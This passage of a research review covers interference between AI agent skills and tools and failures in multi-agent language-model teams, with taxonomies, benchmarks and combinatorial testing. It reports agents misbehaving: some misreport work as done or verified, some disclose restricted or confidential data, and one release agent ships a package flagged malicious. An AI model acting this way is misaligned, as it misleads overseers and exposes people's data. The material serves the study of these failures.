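Razmara and colleagues traced most of the effect to the worked example at the end of each skill file. Each example followed only its own skill's rules, and the models tended to copy one of them. When both files instead ended with an example that satisfied both skills, one skill displaced the other in 1% to 15% of outputs, compared with 45% to 78% before. Telling the model which skill had priority did not get it to follow the neglected rules. The best results came from a single merged file written by Claude Opus 5.5. With that file, all seven models followed 96% to 99% of the rules that could be satisfied together.

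The size of the original loss may not carry over to current agents, because the strongest models tested, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B, are far behind the best models of late 2026, and the researchers had designed the skills to interact. When they reanalysed Yan and colleagues' runs, they found a smaller effect in the same direction. Agents that used both skills met the requirements specific to A about 8 points less often than agents with A alone.

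Merging preserves more than the guard does, but it requires working out how the rules relate. *SkillFusion* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this by sorting pairs of instructions into outright contradictions, competing preferences and repetitions. In one example, a spreadsheet skill recommends an add-on library for editing, while another permits only standard tools for auditing. A merged skill can keep both instructions, even though they look contradictory, by stating which stage of the work each applies to.

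On three benchmarks, task completion rates were about four to five points higher for agents with the merged skills than for agents with skills that a model had merged in three rounds of free rewriting. On the spreadsheet benchmark, joining the files end to end gave worse results than using no skills. A merge also has to be updated when its source skills change. *Learning When Skills Work* (2026) reports that as an automatic optimiser kept refining a skill, the skill and its partner prescribed different actions at more and more points.

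### Competing tools and large libraries

An agent's *tools*, the operations it can call, such as a web search, can also interfere with each other. Many come from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to outside services. Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025) uses "tool-space interference" for cases where reasonable tools or agents work less well because others are present. The task may fail, or it may only take longer and cost more.

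In an example from Microsoft Research, a system called Magentic-One can already reach the code-hosting site GitHub through a web browser or by typing git commands. Adding GitHub's MCP server gives it a third route. The routes don't share all their state, so selecting a different branch of the code in the browser does not change the branch in the terminal. An agent that moves between them may work on the wrong version. This differs from the two checkpoint skills because each tool can do what the agent asked, and the mistake comes from assuming that the tools are on the same branch.

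In *Tool-space Interference*, Easterbrook and Payne explain why developers cannot rely on testing to eliminate such problems. Magentic-One's developers could adjust its agents and tools together until they worked well. Once users can add their own tools, they can create combinations that nobody has tested.

Microsoft Research examined 1,470 MCP servers and found 775 tools that shared a name with another tool. The name "search" appeared on 32 servers. Some agent software rejects duplicate names, while Claude Code avoids the clash by adding a prefix to each name. Prefixes do not indicate which of several similar search tools the model should prefer. The survey shows how often the conditions for interference exist, but Microsoft Research did not measure how often they cause agents to fail.

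Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents*, measured failures as a library of skills grew. They began with only the skills known to help with each task, then enlarged the library to 52, 102 and 202 skills. At 202, the share of tasks that agents completed had fallen by 21 percentage points. The share of runs that used only helpful skills fell from 88.0% to 52.6%. In a task that involved counting coins in a video, agents opened a skill for extracting video frames instead of the skills meant for the task.

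Haiku 4.5 used no skill in 19.1% of runs at the start and 65.9% with the largest library. Sonnet 4.6 kept using skills but more often opened a wrong one. Song and Wei attribute about 14 of the 21 points to these selection errors, and the rest to the longer list making the work itself harder. The effect of selection errors is better established, but mainly for Haiku. For Sonnet, the estimated effect was only 4 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

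Song and Wei found that agents completed fewer tasks, whereas Yan and colleagues found that a similar skill did not reduce completion. These findings are compatible because the studies chose different tasks. Song and Wei kept only tasks where the right skill raised the pass rate by at least four points, so an agent that missed it was likely to fail. Yan and colleagues paired skills that could each do the job, so an agent could finish with either one.

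### Skills that are acceptable alone but not together

Besides conflicting instructions, installing skills together risks giving the agent a combination of abilities that no single skill provides. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research assistant that reads local files and a separate helper that sends data over the internet. A security policy may allow either ability alone but forbid the combination, because together they could leak private files.

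The researchers collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. A scanner looked for eight abilities in each skill and compared them with ten forbidden combinations. It passed 651 skills, which form 211,575 pairs. When the scanner pooled the abilities of each pair, 22.25% matched at least one forbidden combination.

That figure greatly overstates the danger. The scanner matches words in descriptions as well as code, so a phrase such as "no API keys needed" can make a skill look as if it handles passwords. A person reviewed 200 matches, and the results suggest about 18% of all matches are real risks. If the same share holds for pairs, about 4% of all pairs are risky, or roughly 8,600 in this registry. The estimate depends on a single reviewer, who could see two language models' opinions before deciding.

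A risky pair of skills also does not by itself make an agent misbehave. In a control experiment, Wang and colleagues sent the same harmful request to six models and changed only the installed skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, in 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and in 11 of 18 with a risky pair. Compliance depended on the model and the request, and the risky pair did not increase it. The experiment covered only explicit harmful requests, so it did not test whether an agent might leak a file by accident while using two skills for an ordinary task.

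Wang and colleagues propose a check that runs when a user installs a skill. It combines the new skill's abilities with those of the skills already installed and looks for forbidden combinations that were not possible before. It blocks the most serious and warns about the others. The check takes less than a millisecond and finds combinations that scanning each skill alone cannot. But it considers only abilities, so it would not notice that one checkpoint skill forbids commits and the other makes them. If about four in five of its warnings are false, users may also learn to dismiss them, as residents might with IoTMon's false alarms.

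### Measuring an interaction effect

Several of these studies report that performance fell when somebody added a part. This does not by itself establish an interaction, because the new part might be just as harmful alone. To separate the two possibilities, an experimenter needs four scores, including one with neither part present. The *interaction effect* is

score(A and B) − score(A) − score(B) + score(neither)

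This is the change B makes when A is present, minus the change B makes when A is absent. If A and B do not affect each other, the result is zero.

Microsoft's *How to diagnose conflicts between AI agent extensions* (2026), a guide for developers, has an example in which one extension improves results by 15 points, another by 12, and the two together by only 10. Suppose the agent scores 50 with neither. The four scores are then 60 for both, 65 and 62 for each alone, and 50 for neither:

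60 − 65 − 62 + 50 = −17

The pair does 17 points worse than the separate improvements would predict. Microsoft adds that the two would be reinforcing each other if together they gained 20 points, but the formula would then give 70 − 65 − 62 + 50 = −7, which means they would not be. The combination would beat either extension alone but fall short of the 27-point gain expected if they were independent.

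The effect can be negative even when the parts do not conflict. If both extensions correct mostly the same mistakes, the second has little left to improve. The formula also does not capture requirements that the score leaves out. Yan and colleagues' comparison has at least one of the two skills in every run, so it cannot provide the fourth score, although their unrelated skill controls for the effect of a longer list.

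Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five common parts of an agent: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning, and reflection (the agent reviews its own work after each step). Liu defines "interference" as any case where adding a part lowers the score. This differs from the formula, but the published scores are enough to calculate both. The table shows tool use and reflection on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts. Scores run from 0 to 1.

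| Model | Neither | Tool use | Reflection | Both | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.047 | 0.284 | 0.050 | 0.212 | −0.075 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.101 | 0.369 | 0.079 | 0.441 | +0.094 |

Reflection made the smaller model worse at using tools and the larger one better. The two definitions agree for this pair of skills, but they disagree for planning and reflection on the smaller model. Adding planning to reflection lowered the score from 0.050 to 0.037, which Liu would count as interference. But planning without reflection lowered it more, from 0.047 to 0.010, so the interaction effect is positive, at +0.024.

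Each score comes from a single run through 100 questions, so small differences may be noise. When Liu repeated the test ten times on the smaller model, adding reflection to tool use still lowered the average, from 0.233 to 0.193. The comparison is also flawed because the instructions for submitting an answer were part of the tool-use component, so agents without it scored badly whatever else they had. The interaction effects for tool use therefore mostly reflect what the other component did once the agent could answer.

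Across all 32 combinations on the smaller model, adding up the separate effects of the five parts explained about 92% of the variation in scores. Including interactions between pairs made predictions worse, probably because there were too few scores to estimate them. One possible three-way interaction stood out, between tools, structured reasoning and reflection. Adding only structured reasoning to an agent with tools lowered its score to 0.217, and adding only reflection lowered it to 0.212, so a developer who tried the parts one at a time would have rejected both. Adding them together brought the score back to 0.271.

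The extra parts made almost no difference with Claude Haiku 4.5, a more capable model, for which Liu reports scores between 0.395 and 0.398. But Haiku 4.5 was also one of the models that often passed over the installed skill when Yan and colleagues added a similar one. A stronger model may be less affected by unnecessary advice on how to think, but it still cannot determine from two similar descriptions which skill contains the rule its user cares about.

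## Language-model agents working together

In a *multi-agent team*, several language-model agents have separate instructions and each sees only part of the work, so they have to exchange the information they lack. A coding agent with overlapping skills, by contrast, is a single model that can read all its instructions.

### How a team works

Developers give each agent a *role*, made up of written instructions and usually some tools. In ChatDev, which imitates a software company, agents act as executives, programmers, reviewers and testers. An agent passes work to another through a *handoff*, a message that contains a task or a result. Many teams also have a shared memory, such as a folder or a customer record, that several agents can read and change. In some teams the agents act in a fixed order, while in others, such as Magentic-One, a manager agent decides which agent acts next.

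Most programs in the earlier cases exchanged signals or data in a fixed form. Two features might interpret a telephone's "#" differently, but each interpreted it the same way every time. Agents in a team write to each other in ordinary language, so a message can lose a qualification whenever an agent restates it. Their behaviour also varies between runs of the same task, so one successful test proves little. And because an agent's role is defined only by text, the agent can reinterpret it partway through a task.

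### Fourteen ways to fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 traces (complete logs of runs) from seven frameworks for building teams of language-model agents, including ChatDev and Magentic-One. The researchers first read 150 traces and developed categories from the failures they found. Annotators then labelled samples independently and refined the category definitions until they largely agreed. Their final agreement score was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A language model then labelled the full set using these definitions.

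The result is a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in three groups. The table gives each mode's share of all the failures found.

| Group | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Ignores a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Acts outside its role | 1.5% |
| | Repeats finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Loses earlier conversation | 2.8% |
| | Does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
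| | Fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifts from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholds information | 0.8% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Checking the result (23.5%) | Stops too early | 6.2% |
| | Checks nothing, or only part | 8.2% |
| | Checks wrongly | 9.1% |

In one run, a supervisor agent tried to log in to a phone service with an email address as the username. The agent responsible for the phone knew that the service required a phone number but didn't say so, and the supervisor didn't ask. They went back and forth until the task failed.

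Only two of the 14 failure modes require a second agent by definition: withholding information from another agent and ignoring another agent's input. Together they make up less than 3% of the failures. An agent working alone can repeat steps or act against its own reasoning. Another agent may still cause such a failure, for example by sending a confusing reply, but one cannot tell this from the label alone.

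Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix ChatDev without changing its model. Clarifying the agents' roles raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25% to 34%. The rate reached 41% when they changed the order of work so that a run ended only after the agent acting as chief technology officer had confirmed every review. The system's design therefore affected its performance, but most tasks still failed.

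"Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" conjectures that better models alone would not remove all 14 failure modes it identifies, since organisations of very capable people also fail when they are badly structured. This was not tested on models much stronger than GPT-4o, which have since become available.

### Company rules that span several agents

A set of test scenarios from October 2026 allows a stricter check because each scenario has a rule that the team must follow. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) studied rules that apply to a whole company rather than to one agent. Suppose a company limits compensation to $40 per customer per quarter. If its support, billing and customer retention agents each pay the same customer $15 in one quarter, each payment may be within that agent's own limit, but the $45 total exceeds the company's limit.

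Their taxonomy has 13 risks, arranged by the kind of work in which a team can lose a rule:

- Repeated actions must stay within shared limits.
- Reviewers must weigh the evidence independently, and the others must be able to see their objections.
- Handoffs, summaries and records must preserve what somebody has decided, on what evidence and from which source.
- Delegation must preserve the permissions of the person who made the original request.
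- Routing must send work to an agent that has shown it can do the job.

Ma and colleagues count a broken rule as an interaction failure only if they can identify the point where roles meet, show how it contributed to the violation, confirm that the rule was actually broken at the end, and cite the log steps that connect these. They record task completion separately, because a team can settle a customer's complaint by paying $45 and still break a rule.

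To build a scenario, the researchers define the roles, the tools and the point where the rule could fail. They add reference evidence, such as a list of the data each employee may see, then vary conditions like deadlines or pressure to perform. A program checks results it can read directly, such as total payments, and a fixed language model judges questions of meaning. They built scenarios for five of the 13 risks.

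| Scenario | How the rule failed | Runs with the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Payments together exceeded the cap | 47 of 60 |
| Incident report | The reviewer wrongly blamed a supplier, as a vice-president had suggested | 24 of 120 |
| Discount | The final email misstated whether the company had approved a discount, or whether anyone had applied for approval | 38 of 150 |
| Restricted data | An agent with wide access answered a request, and the data reached someone not entitled to it | 70 of 90 |
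| Contract review | The contract bypassed the reviewer who had the relevant policy | 149 of 240 |

In the incident scenario, reviewers repeated a false claim about the supplier in 20% of runs when a vice-president with power over them made it, and in 1.7% when an intern made the same claim. They also opened fewer evidence records when the claim came from the vice-president. In a follow-up, power over the reviewer raised the error rate by 25 percentage points and the title alone did not raise it, but the sample of 48 runs is too small to be conclusive.

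In the restricted-data scenario, the agent with wide access could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but it did not ask in any of the 90 runs.

### A discount that nobody approved

One run of the discount scenario shows how a rule can disappear in small steps. The company's pricing committee has to approve the discount.

| Stage | What it contains | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting transcript | A finance manager is personally inclined to support an 18% discount. The committee has not approved it. | nothing |
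| Summary | The manager supports the discount. | that the committee has not approved it |
| Customer record | The request is marked as reviewed. | that the support was one person's opinion |
| Email to the customer | The company has approved the discount. | that nobody has made a decision |

Most of these steps are easy to defend. A summary is supposed to be shorter than the transcript. The next agent, working from the summary, cannot preserve a limitation that the summary leaves out, and the agent that writes to customers has good reason to rely on the company's own records. None of the agents rejected the rule about the committee, but the request was passed on without the information needed to apply it.

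The other runs of this scenario show a similar pattern. In 94% of cases, the first summary misstated how certain the information was, but it misreported the decision in only 2%. In the next stage, the customer record, the decision was wrong in 29% of cases. Checking the first summary for false decisions would therefore have found almost nothing, even though most of the summaries already misstated the certainty.

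When a handoff introduces incorrect information, later steps can stop it from reaching the customer. The team caught it in 60 of 96 such cases.

### Failure rates with 2026 models

Ma and colleagues ran each scenario with ten models. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the failure occurred. It leaves out two models that took part in only one or two scenarios, but the bottom row includes them.

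| Model | Compensation | Incident report | Discount | Restricted data | Contract review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33 | 0 | 13 | 67 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 33 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 0 | – | 89 | 79 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83 | 50 | 60 | 100 | 38 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 100 | 67 | 20 | 89 | 83 |
| Grok 4.3 | 83 | 25 | 7 | 100 | 79 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 89 | 38 |
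| Qwen 3.5 397B | 100 | 8 | 33 | 100 | 88 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 33 | 27 | 100 | 92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | – | 33 | 11 | 88 |
| All runs | 78 | 20 | 25 | 78 | 62 |

Better models alone are not enough to prevent these failures, which do not all become less common as models improve. DeepSeek V3.2 blamed the supplier in half its runs and V4 Pro never did, but V4 Pro sent contracts to the wrong reviewer about twice as often as V3.2. Llama 3.3, the oldest model in the table, disclosed restricted data least often, and no model was safest in all five scenarios.

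Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each model ran each scenario between six and 24 times. The scenarios are designed to bring out failures, so the failure rates do not predict how often a real company would see them. The list includes no models from Anthropic or Google and none from OpenAI's GPT-6 series. GPT-5.6 Terra had or tied for the lowest rate in three of the five scenarios, so stronger models may well do better.

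Checking other agents' work is a more general weakness. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the 14 categories to runs with three models. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect checking appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. The link between bad checks and failure is partly true by definition, because a check that approves a wrong answer is incorrect. But the differences between the models suggest this failure mode depends on the model.

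In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) found no agent that went back to the source to check another agent's factual claim. They looked at more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. The agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they didn't fetch a document again to check another agent's description of it. The researchers relied partly on automatic tagging, which could have missed a few cases.

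The conjecture has held so far, but only in the sense that newer models fail less in some ways while other failures persist. The results do not show that it will always hold. An agent that asked about the requester's permissions whenever it handled restricted data would avoid most of the disclosures without any change to the workflow.

### Repairs that worked

Ma and colleagues also used a sequence of language-model agents to repair their scenarios. An auditor agent, which is not told which risk the scenario tests, reads the log of a run and reports where a rule failed. A second agent changes the workflow, a third reviews the change, and the researchers then run the scenario again. The task and the models that perform it stay the same.

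For restricted data, the repair attached the requester's permissions to the request, so those permissions applied to every agent that handled it. For the incident report, the repair added an independent check of the evidence before anything entered the official record. Neither failure occurred in 20 new runs, and the teams still answered the requests and completed the reports.

Across all five scenarios, the original failure occurred in three of 100 new runs, all in the discount scenario, which depends most on the wording of messages. Enforcing a spending cap is easier than making every summary preserve the difference between "inclined to support" and "approved".

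These are good results, but all the retests used one model. The auditor also reported 30 other problems in the new runs, including 14 related risks and 14 ordinary operational failures. A repair can therefore remove its target failure but leave others in the same workflow.

### Problems that developers report

Failures in real projects are often more ordinary. For *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Rehman, Kashif and colleagues collected 22,848 closed problem reports from 21 projects. Many did not involve agents working together, so the researchers used a language model and manual checks to select 944 that did.

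The most common problems concerned orchestration and execution, meaning how the software assigns work to agents and runs it. The most frequent causes were faults in the workflow, tool connections and memory, and the usual solution was to change the workflow.

In one reported problem with CrewAI, a popular framework, a manager agent passed instructions to another agent as a dictionary, a structured set of named values. The receiving code accepted only plain text and rejected the message. The developer who reported the problem proposed a fixed message format in JSON, a standard way of writing structured data. The dictionary was a sensible way to organise the instructions, and the receiving code was right to enforce its own format, but the two were incompatible.

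The 944 reports are a poor guide to how often teams fail. People report what they notice, so a failure that produces an error, such as a rejected message, is more likely to be reported than one that doesn't, such as an email about an unapproved discount. The selection was also narrow. The researchers judged that 102 of 500 randomly sampled reports (about 20%) concerned multi-agent problems, but the final set is only 4% of the total.

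### Agents with different owners

The agents in the discount scenario all work for the same company, but Shekkizhar and colleagues studied agents that act for different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller. They created 488 scenarios in areas including law, software and commerce. Each agent ran in its own container with private files and permissions, and could reach the others only by sending messages. They derived 20 failure modes from the logs, including some that can occur only when the agents' interests conflict, such as disclosing a client's secrets to the other side.

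Agents often did not contact each other, even though every agent could look up the others in a directory. Whether they did depended mainly on whether the task named the documents that another agent held. In an antitrust case, the lead agent listed an expert's report and a sales file as "not provided" without asking the agents that held them.

In another scenario, a security agent marked a software package as malicious and recommended blocking its release, but the agent in charge of releases shipped it anyway. No rule required the release agent to act on the security agent's evidence, so the warning was only a message it could ignore. A car's integration component would have needed a rule for this conflict.

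Failure is also harder to define when agents have different owners. An agent should withhold its client's highest price in a negotiation, but not evidence in an investigation. In a dispute over poor service, a customer's agent and a supplier's agent filed matching settlements of $24,000. The agreement passed all ten checks on the outcome, but the supplier's agent scored four out of ten for conduct because it revealed confidential details about the cause of the fault.

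The most reliable protections were rules outside the agents. In a sealed-bid auction, deceptive agents gained nothing because the auction always awarded the item to the highest authorised bid. In some software tasks, an automatic comparison rejected results that differed from the expected values. Replacing the messaging protocol had no consistent effect, which suggests that the content of messages matters more than how they are sent.

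### A conversation that lasted nine days

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let six agents run continuously for two weeks with email accounts and access to Discord, a chat service. Twenty researchers could interact with the agents and try to make them fail.

Early on, two agents called Ash and Flux seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their alarmed owner shut Flux down. A person had actually been prompting them every few messages. As with many of Wikipedia's bot reverts, the exchange was less serious than it looked in the log.

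The researchers then tried to create a real loop. Someone who did not own the agents told each of them to reply to the other's posts with its thoughts and a further question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or fewer than 7,000 a day. Flux also scheduled a job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

Both agents followed their instructions without malfunctioning, but the instructions had no stopping condition, much as with the two copies of Call ASAP. Without being asked, the agents turned the conversation into a joint project, designed a protocol for coordinating with each other and wrote it up as a skill.

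Two other agents, Doug and Mira, coordinated in a more useful way. A researcher had asked both to move a file on their owner's server, and Doug refused while Mira complied. Later their owner reminded them to check their email, and each posted a summary of its recent work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that the request was part of a suspicious pattern. Mira agreed to stop accepting such requests from that researcher and asked their owner for guidance. Nobody had told them to discuss the requests or agree on a policy.

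Agreement between agents is not always a safeguard. On another occasion, somebody emailed Doug and Mira to say that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. Both correctly rejected the claim, and each treated the other's judgement as support. But both had checked the claim by asking the Discord account in dispute, so they would have rejected it just as confidently if it had been true.

Each pair of agents seems to have had a single owner, so these cases are evidence about agents that talk freely rather than about conflicts between owners. The study was also designed to find examples of failure, not to measure how often failures occur.

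### Would the failure vanish if either agent ran alone?

This question distinguishes interaction failures from errors by one agent. It restates the formal test from the telephone research, and the car researchers applied it when they reran a traffic situation with only the responsible feature. Applying it to language-model agents takes more care, for two reasons.

Language-model agents behave differently from run to run. GPT-5.6 Terra exceeded the compensation cap in two of six runs, so a tester would learn very little from seeing a single agent keep to the cap once. The tester has to repeat both the single-agent and multi-agent versions and compare how often each exceeds the cap.

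The agents also divide the work, so neither may be able to finish it alone. The tester can get around this by giving one agent the whole job, with all the files and permissions, or by keeping an agent in its role and replacing the other agents' messages with correct ones. If the agent writing to the customer is told that the committee has not approved the discount and still announces that it has, the error is its own. If it writes a correct email instead, the original error came from the handoff.

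Applied to the cases so far, the test gives mixed answers:

- The CrewAI fault needs both sides. The manager's instructions are valid, and the receiving code works when it gets plain text.
- The nine-day conversation also needs both agents, since either one would have fallen silent without replies.
- In another of Shapira and colleagues' trials, a researcher asked Ash to keep watch on a file. Ash started two background programs that would run for ever and reported that the job was done. No other agent was involved, so this was a plain error.

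A less obvious case comes from traces that Cemri and colleagues collected and Ma and colleagues later audited. An agent was supposed to test a software repair but could not because a library was missing. It reported the problem and included the output it expected from the test. The planning agent, which had only this report, mistook the expected output for a real result and declared the repair verified. Either agent might have avoided the mistake if it had done the whole job, but only rerunning the task that way could confirm this.

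Ma and colleagues directly compared teams with models working alone only for contract review, where they ran the models alone 90 times. The teams were worse at detecting the decisive problem, so the models' own ability does not fully explain the failures. For the other scenarios, they inferred the role of the interaction from the logs, which is weaker evidence because a log does not show what would have happened without the handoff.

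With different owners, the test may be impossible to run at all, since no single party can see every agent's instructions and files.

### Emergent failures or ordinary design faults

Many of the agent-team failures that reports often describe as "emergent" are arguably ordinary design faults. System design is the largest group of failures in the taxonomy of Cemri and colleagues. *MASLab* (2025) analysed AgentVerse, a framework whose agents must first recruit a team in a prescribed format, and found that 57% of its failures on a set of mathematics problems were answers in the wrong format. The test used a small model from 2024, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, but the CrewAI report describes much the same fault.

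Some failures also look predictable. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared ways of organising agents that make forecasts. When agents criticised each other's work, a correct minority view could disappear. When they worked in sequence, later agents gave a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. The paper concludes that predicting likely failures from a team's configuration "appears feasible". Calling a failure emergent adds little if it could have been predicted this way.

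An ordinary fault can still be an interaction. The sceptic is right that these failures need no special explanation, and the lost discount rule and the exposure of Bob's email address both have complete explanations. But *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can result from interactions even when every component works as designed. The CrewAI mismatch is an ordinary fault, and the manager and the receiving code could still both have passed separate tests.

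The claim about prediction also rests on only three cases, which the researchers explained after seeing the results. Interactions can look obvious in hindsight, as the AWS race did.

The sceptical account is weakest when agents change the rules while they run. A reader of the instructions for Ash and Flux could have predicted an endless exchange, but not the protocol the two agents wrote. Mira's instructions did not contain the stricter policy it adopted after Doug's warning. A developer who checks only the initial configuration will not have checked the rules such a team follows a week later.

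## What the cases share, and which tests find which interactions

The unapproved discount and the call that reached a blocked number involved very different software, but in both, one part relied on an assumption that another part made false. The table gives one example from each of the eight cases.

| Example | What the parts shared | What one part assumed | Did timing matter? | Who owned the parts | How it came to light |
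|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call screening and forwarding | a call | The number dialled is the number reached. | Only the order did | one telephone company, later several | Researchers studied combinations of features |
| Negotiating agents and a key code | a call and a tree of goals | A caller who agrees to give a code has one. | No | subscribers and network companies | a worked example on paper |
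| Mathbot and FrescoBot | the text of a page | A shortened link stays short. | Yes, over weeks | two volunteers | An editor raised it after two and a half years |
| Heater and window apps | the air in a room | Only the weather makes the room hot. | Yes, over an hour or more | one household, with apps by different authors | Researchers analysed apps and tested houses |
| Cruise control and sign recognition | brakes and throttle | A command to brake reaches the brakes. | Yes, within seconds | one company | tests in a driving simulator |
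| Amazon's Enactors | a DNS record | A plan that was new when checked is still new. | Yes, because one Enactor was late | one company | a major outage |
| Two "checkpoint" skills | one model and a git history | A request for a handover note leads the model to this skill. | No | one user, with skills by different authors | an experiment that checked each rule |
| The unapproved discount | messages and a customer record | The record preserves what the meeting decided. | Only the order did | one company | a test built around a known rule |

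Each assumption is reasonable while the part runs alone, so testing the part alone tends to confirm it. Researchers found most of these problems by looking for them, and live use exposed only the Wikipedia loop and the Amazon outage. That partly reflects where published examples come from, so the last column is a poor guide to how companies usually discover interactions.

Amazon's delayed Enactor relied on an earlier check that no longer held, and the same flaw can occur in quite different software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes an imaginary company whose purchasing agent may spend up to $20,000. During a negotiation lasting several days, the company lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a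 price above the new limit.

### Local rules for a global aim

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, offer a general explanation for such failures. A designer wants the whole system to behave in a certain way, which they call the global specification, F\*. Each agent sees only part of the system and controls only its own actions, so the designer has to write a local specification for each one. Together the N agents satisfy

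F̂ = F̂₁ ∧ F̂₂ ∧ … ∧ F̂ₙ

where F̂₁ is the first agent's specification and so on. F̂ usually only approximates F\*. Altmann and colleagues use "emergence" for behaviour that satisfies F̂ but violates F\*. For Amazon, F\* would include the requirement that DynamoDB's name always leads to working addresses. The local rules were to apply new plans and delete old ones.

Developers lose part of an aim when they divide it among several agents, a loss particular to systems like these. They approximate again when they build each agent, as in all software, because a program or a trained model rarely meets its specification perfectly.

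Altmann and colleagues demonstrated feature interaction in two small grid worlds, where an agent lost 1 point for every step and gained 50 for reaching a target. They developed each agent without the other present, as if two companies had supplied them. Some agents planned a route, and others learned by trial and error.

In one world, two agents should collect all the coins in as few steps as possible. The left-hand agent starts equally far from a coin above it and a coin to its right. If it goes right, the other agent, which is closer to that coin, takes it first and then takes each of the remaining coins. The left-hand agent follows the other agent without collecting anything. In an example with five coins, this took 20 steps.

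To fix the planning agents, the researchers made the cost of a step depend on its row, so the left-hand agent favoured the upper coin. For the learning agents, they made a coin count as farther away if another agent stood in the path. The agents then divided the coins between them. Chasing occurred in 15 of 20 random arrangements of coins, and the fixes saved at least four steps on average.

The other world has two rooms joined by a doorway, and each agent has to reach a flag in the opposite room. Both start equally far from the doorway, arrive together and block each other until the program stops after 30 steps. When the researchers sent one of the learning agents on a short detour first, both agents reached their flags in an average of 13 steps. Uneven step costs let the planning agents reach theirs in 16.8 steps. Like the two copies of Call ASAP, the agents failed because they did the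 same thing at the same time, and making them differ was enough to fix the problem.

The fixes required someone who had seen the failure and knew the map. Altmann and colleagues also assume that the designer knows F\* accurately, which they acknowledge may not hold in practice. Nobody had written down that the homeowner wanted the windows closed when the house was empty. When Alice wants to hide her number from Bob and Bob wants to see it, there is no single F\* for the local rules to approximate.

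### Covering every pair

If the failures come from combinations of features, tests should cover those combinations. Twenty features that can each be on or off have 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 1,048,576 possible configurations. That is too many configurations to test by hand, but eight well-chosen ones include every combination of settings for any two features. Testing such a set is called *pairwise testing*, and the list of configurations is a *covering array*.

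A small array is easy to build for the three email programs in Bob's three-way conflict: the remailer, the auto-reply that answers only people in his address book, and the add-on that saves addresses. The array has one row for each of the four possible settings of the first two programs, and the third is on in the rows where exactly one of the others is on.

| Test | Remailer | Auto-reply | Address saver |
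|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Any two columns now contain all four combinations: both off, both on, and each on without the other. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the same array for a device with three switches.

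The array also misses the leak of Bob's identity, which happens only when all three programs are on. None of the four tests includes that configuration, so all four would pass. Covering every combination of the three programs takes all eight configurations.

For 20 features, start with one configuration in which everything is off. Add seven more, and turn each feature on in exactly four of the seven, choosing a different set of four for each feature. There are 35 ways to choose four configurations out of seven, which is more than enough. Now take any two features:

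- Both are off in the first configuration.
- Both are on somewhere, because two sets of four cannot fit into seven configurations without overlapping.
- Each is on somewhere without the other, because the two sets are the same size but not identical.

Eight configurations can cover up to 35 features. This helps with telephone systems, where it matters which user has each feature. Three users with ten features each give 30 on/off settings, which is within the limit.

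Larger groups need more tests, but not unmanageably many. Kuhn and colleagues give an array of 13 tests that covers every group of three among ten on/off settings, which have 1,024 configurations in all. For 34 settings, 33 tests are enough. In general the number of tests grows in proportion to

vᵗ log n

where n is the number of settings, v is how many values each can take, and t is the size of the groups. Adding features is cheap because n appears only inside the logarithm. Moving from pairs to groups of three roughly doubles the work for on/off settings, and multiplies it by about ten for settings with ten values each.

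### How many conditions a failure needs

How many conditions to test together depends on how many it takes to trigger real failures. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data, and compared the results with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. The 2010 guide added two more sets of data. The table gives the percentage of failures that the stated number of conditions, or fewer, could trigger.

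| System | One condition | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four | Most conditions that any failure needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | four |
| NASA system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | four |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | five |
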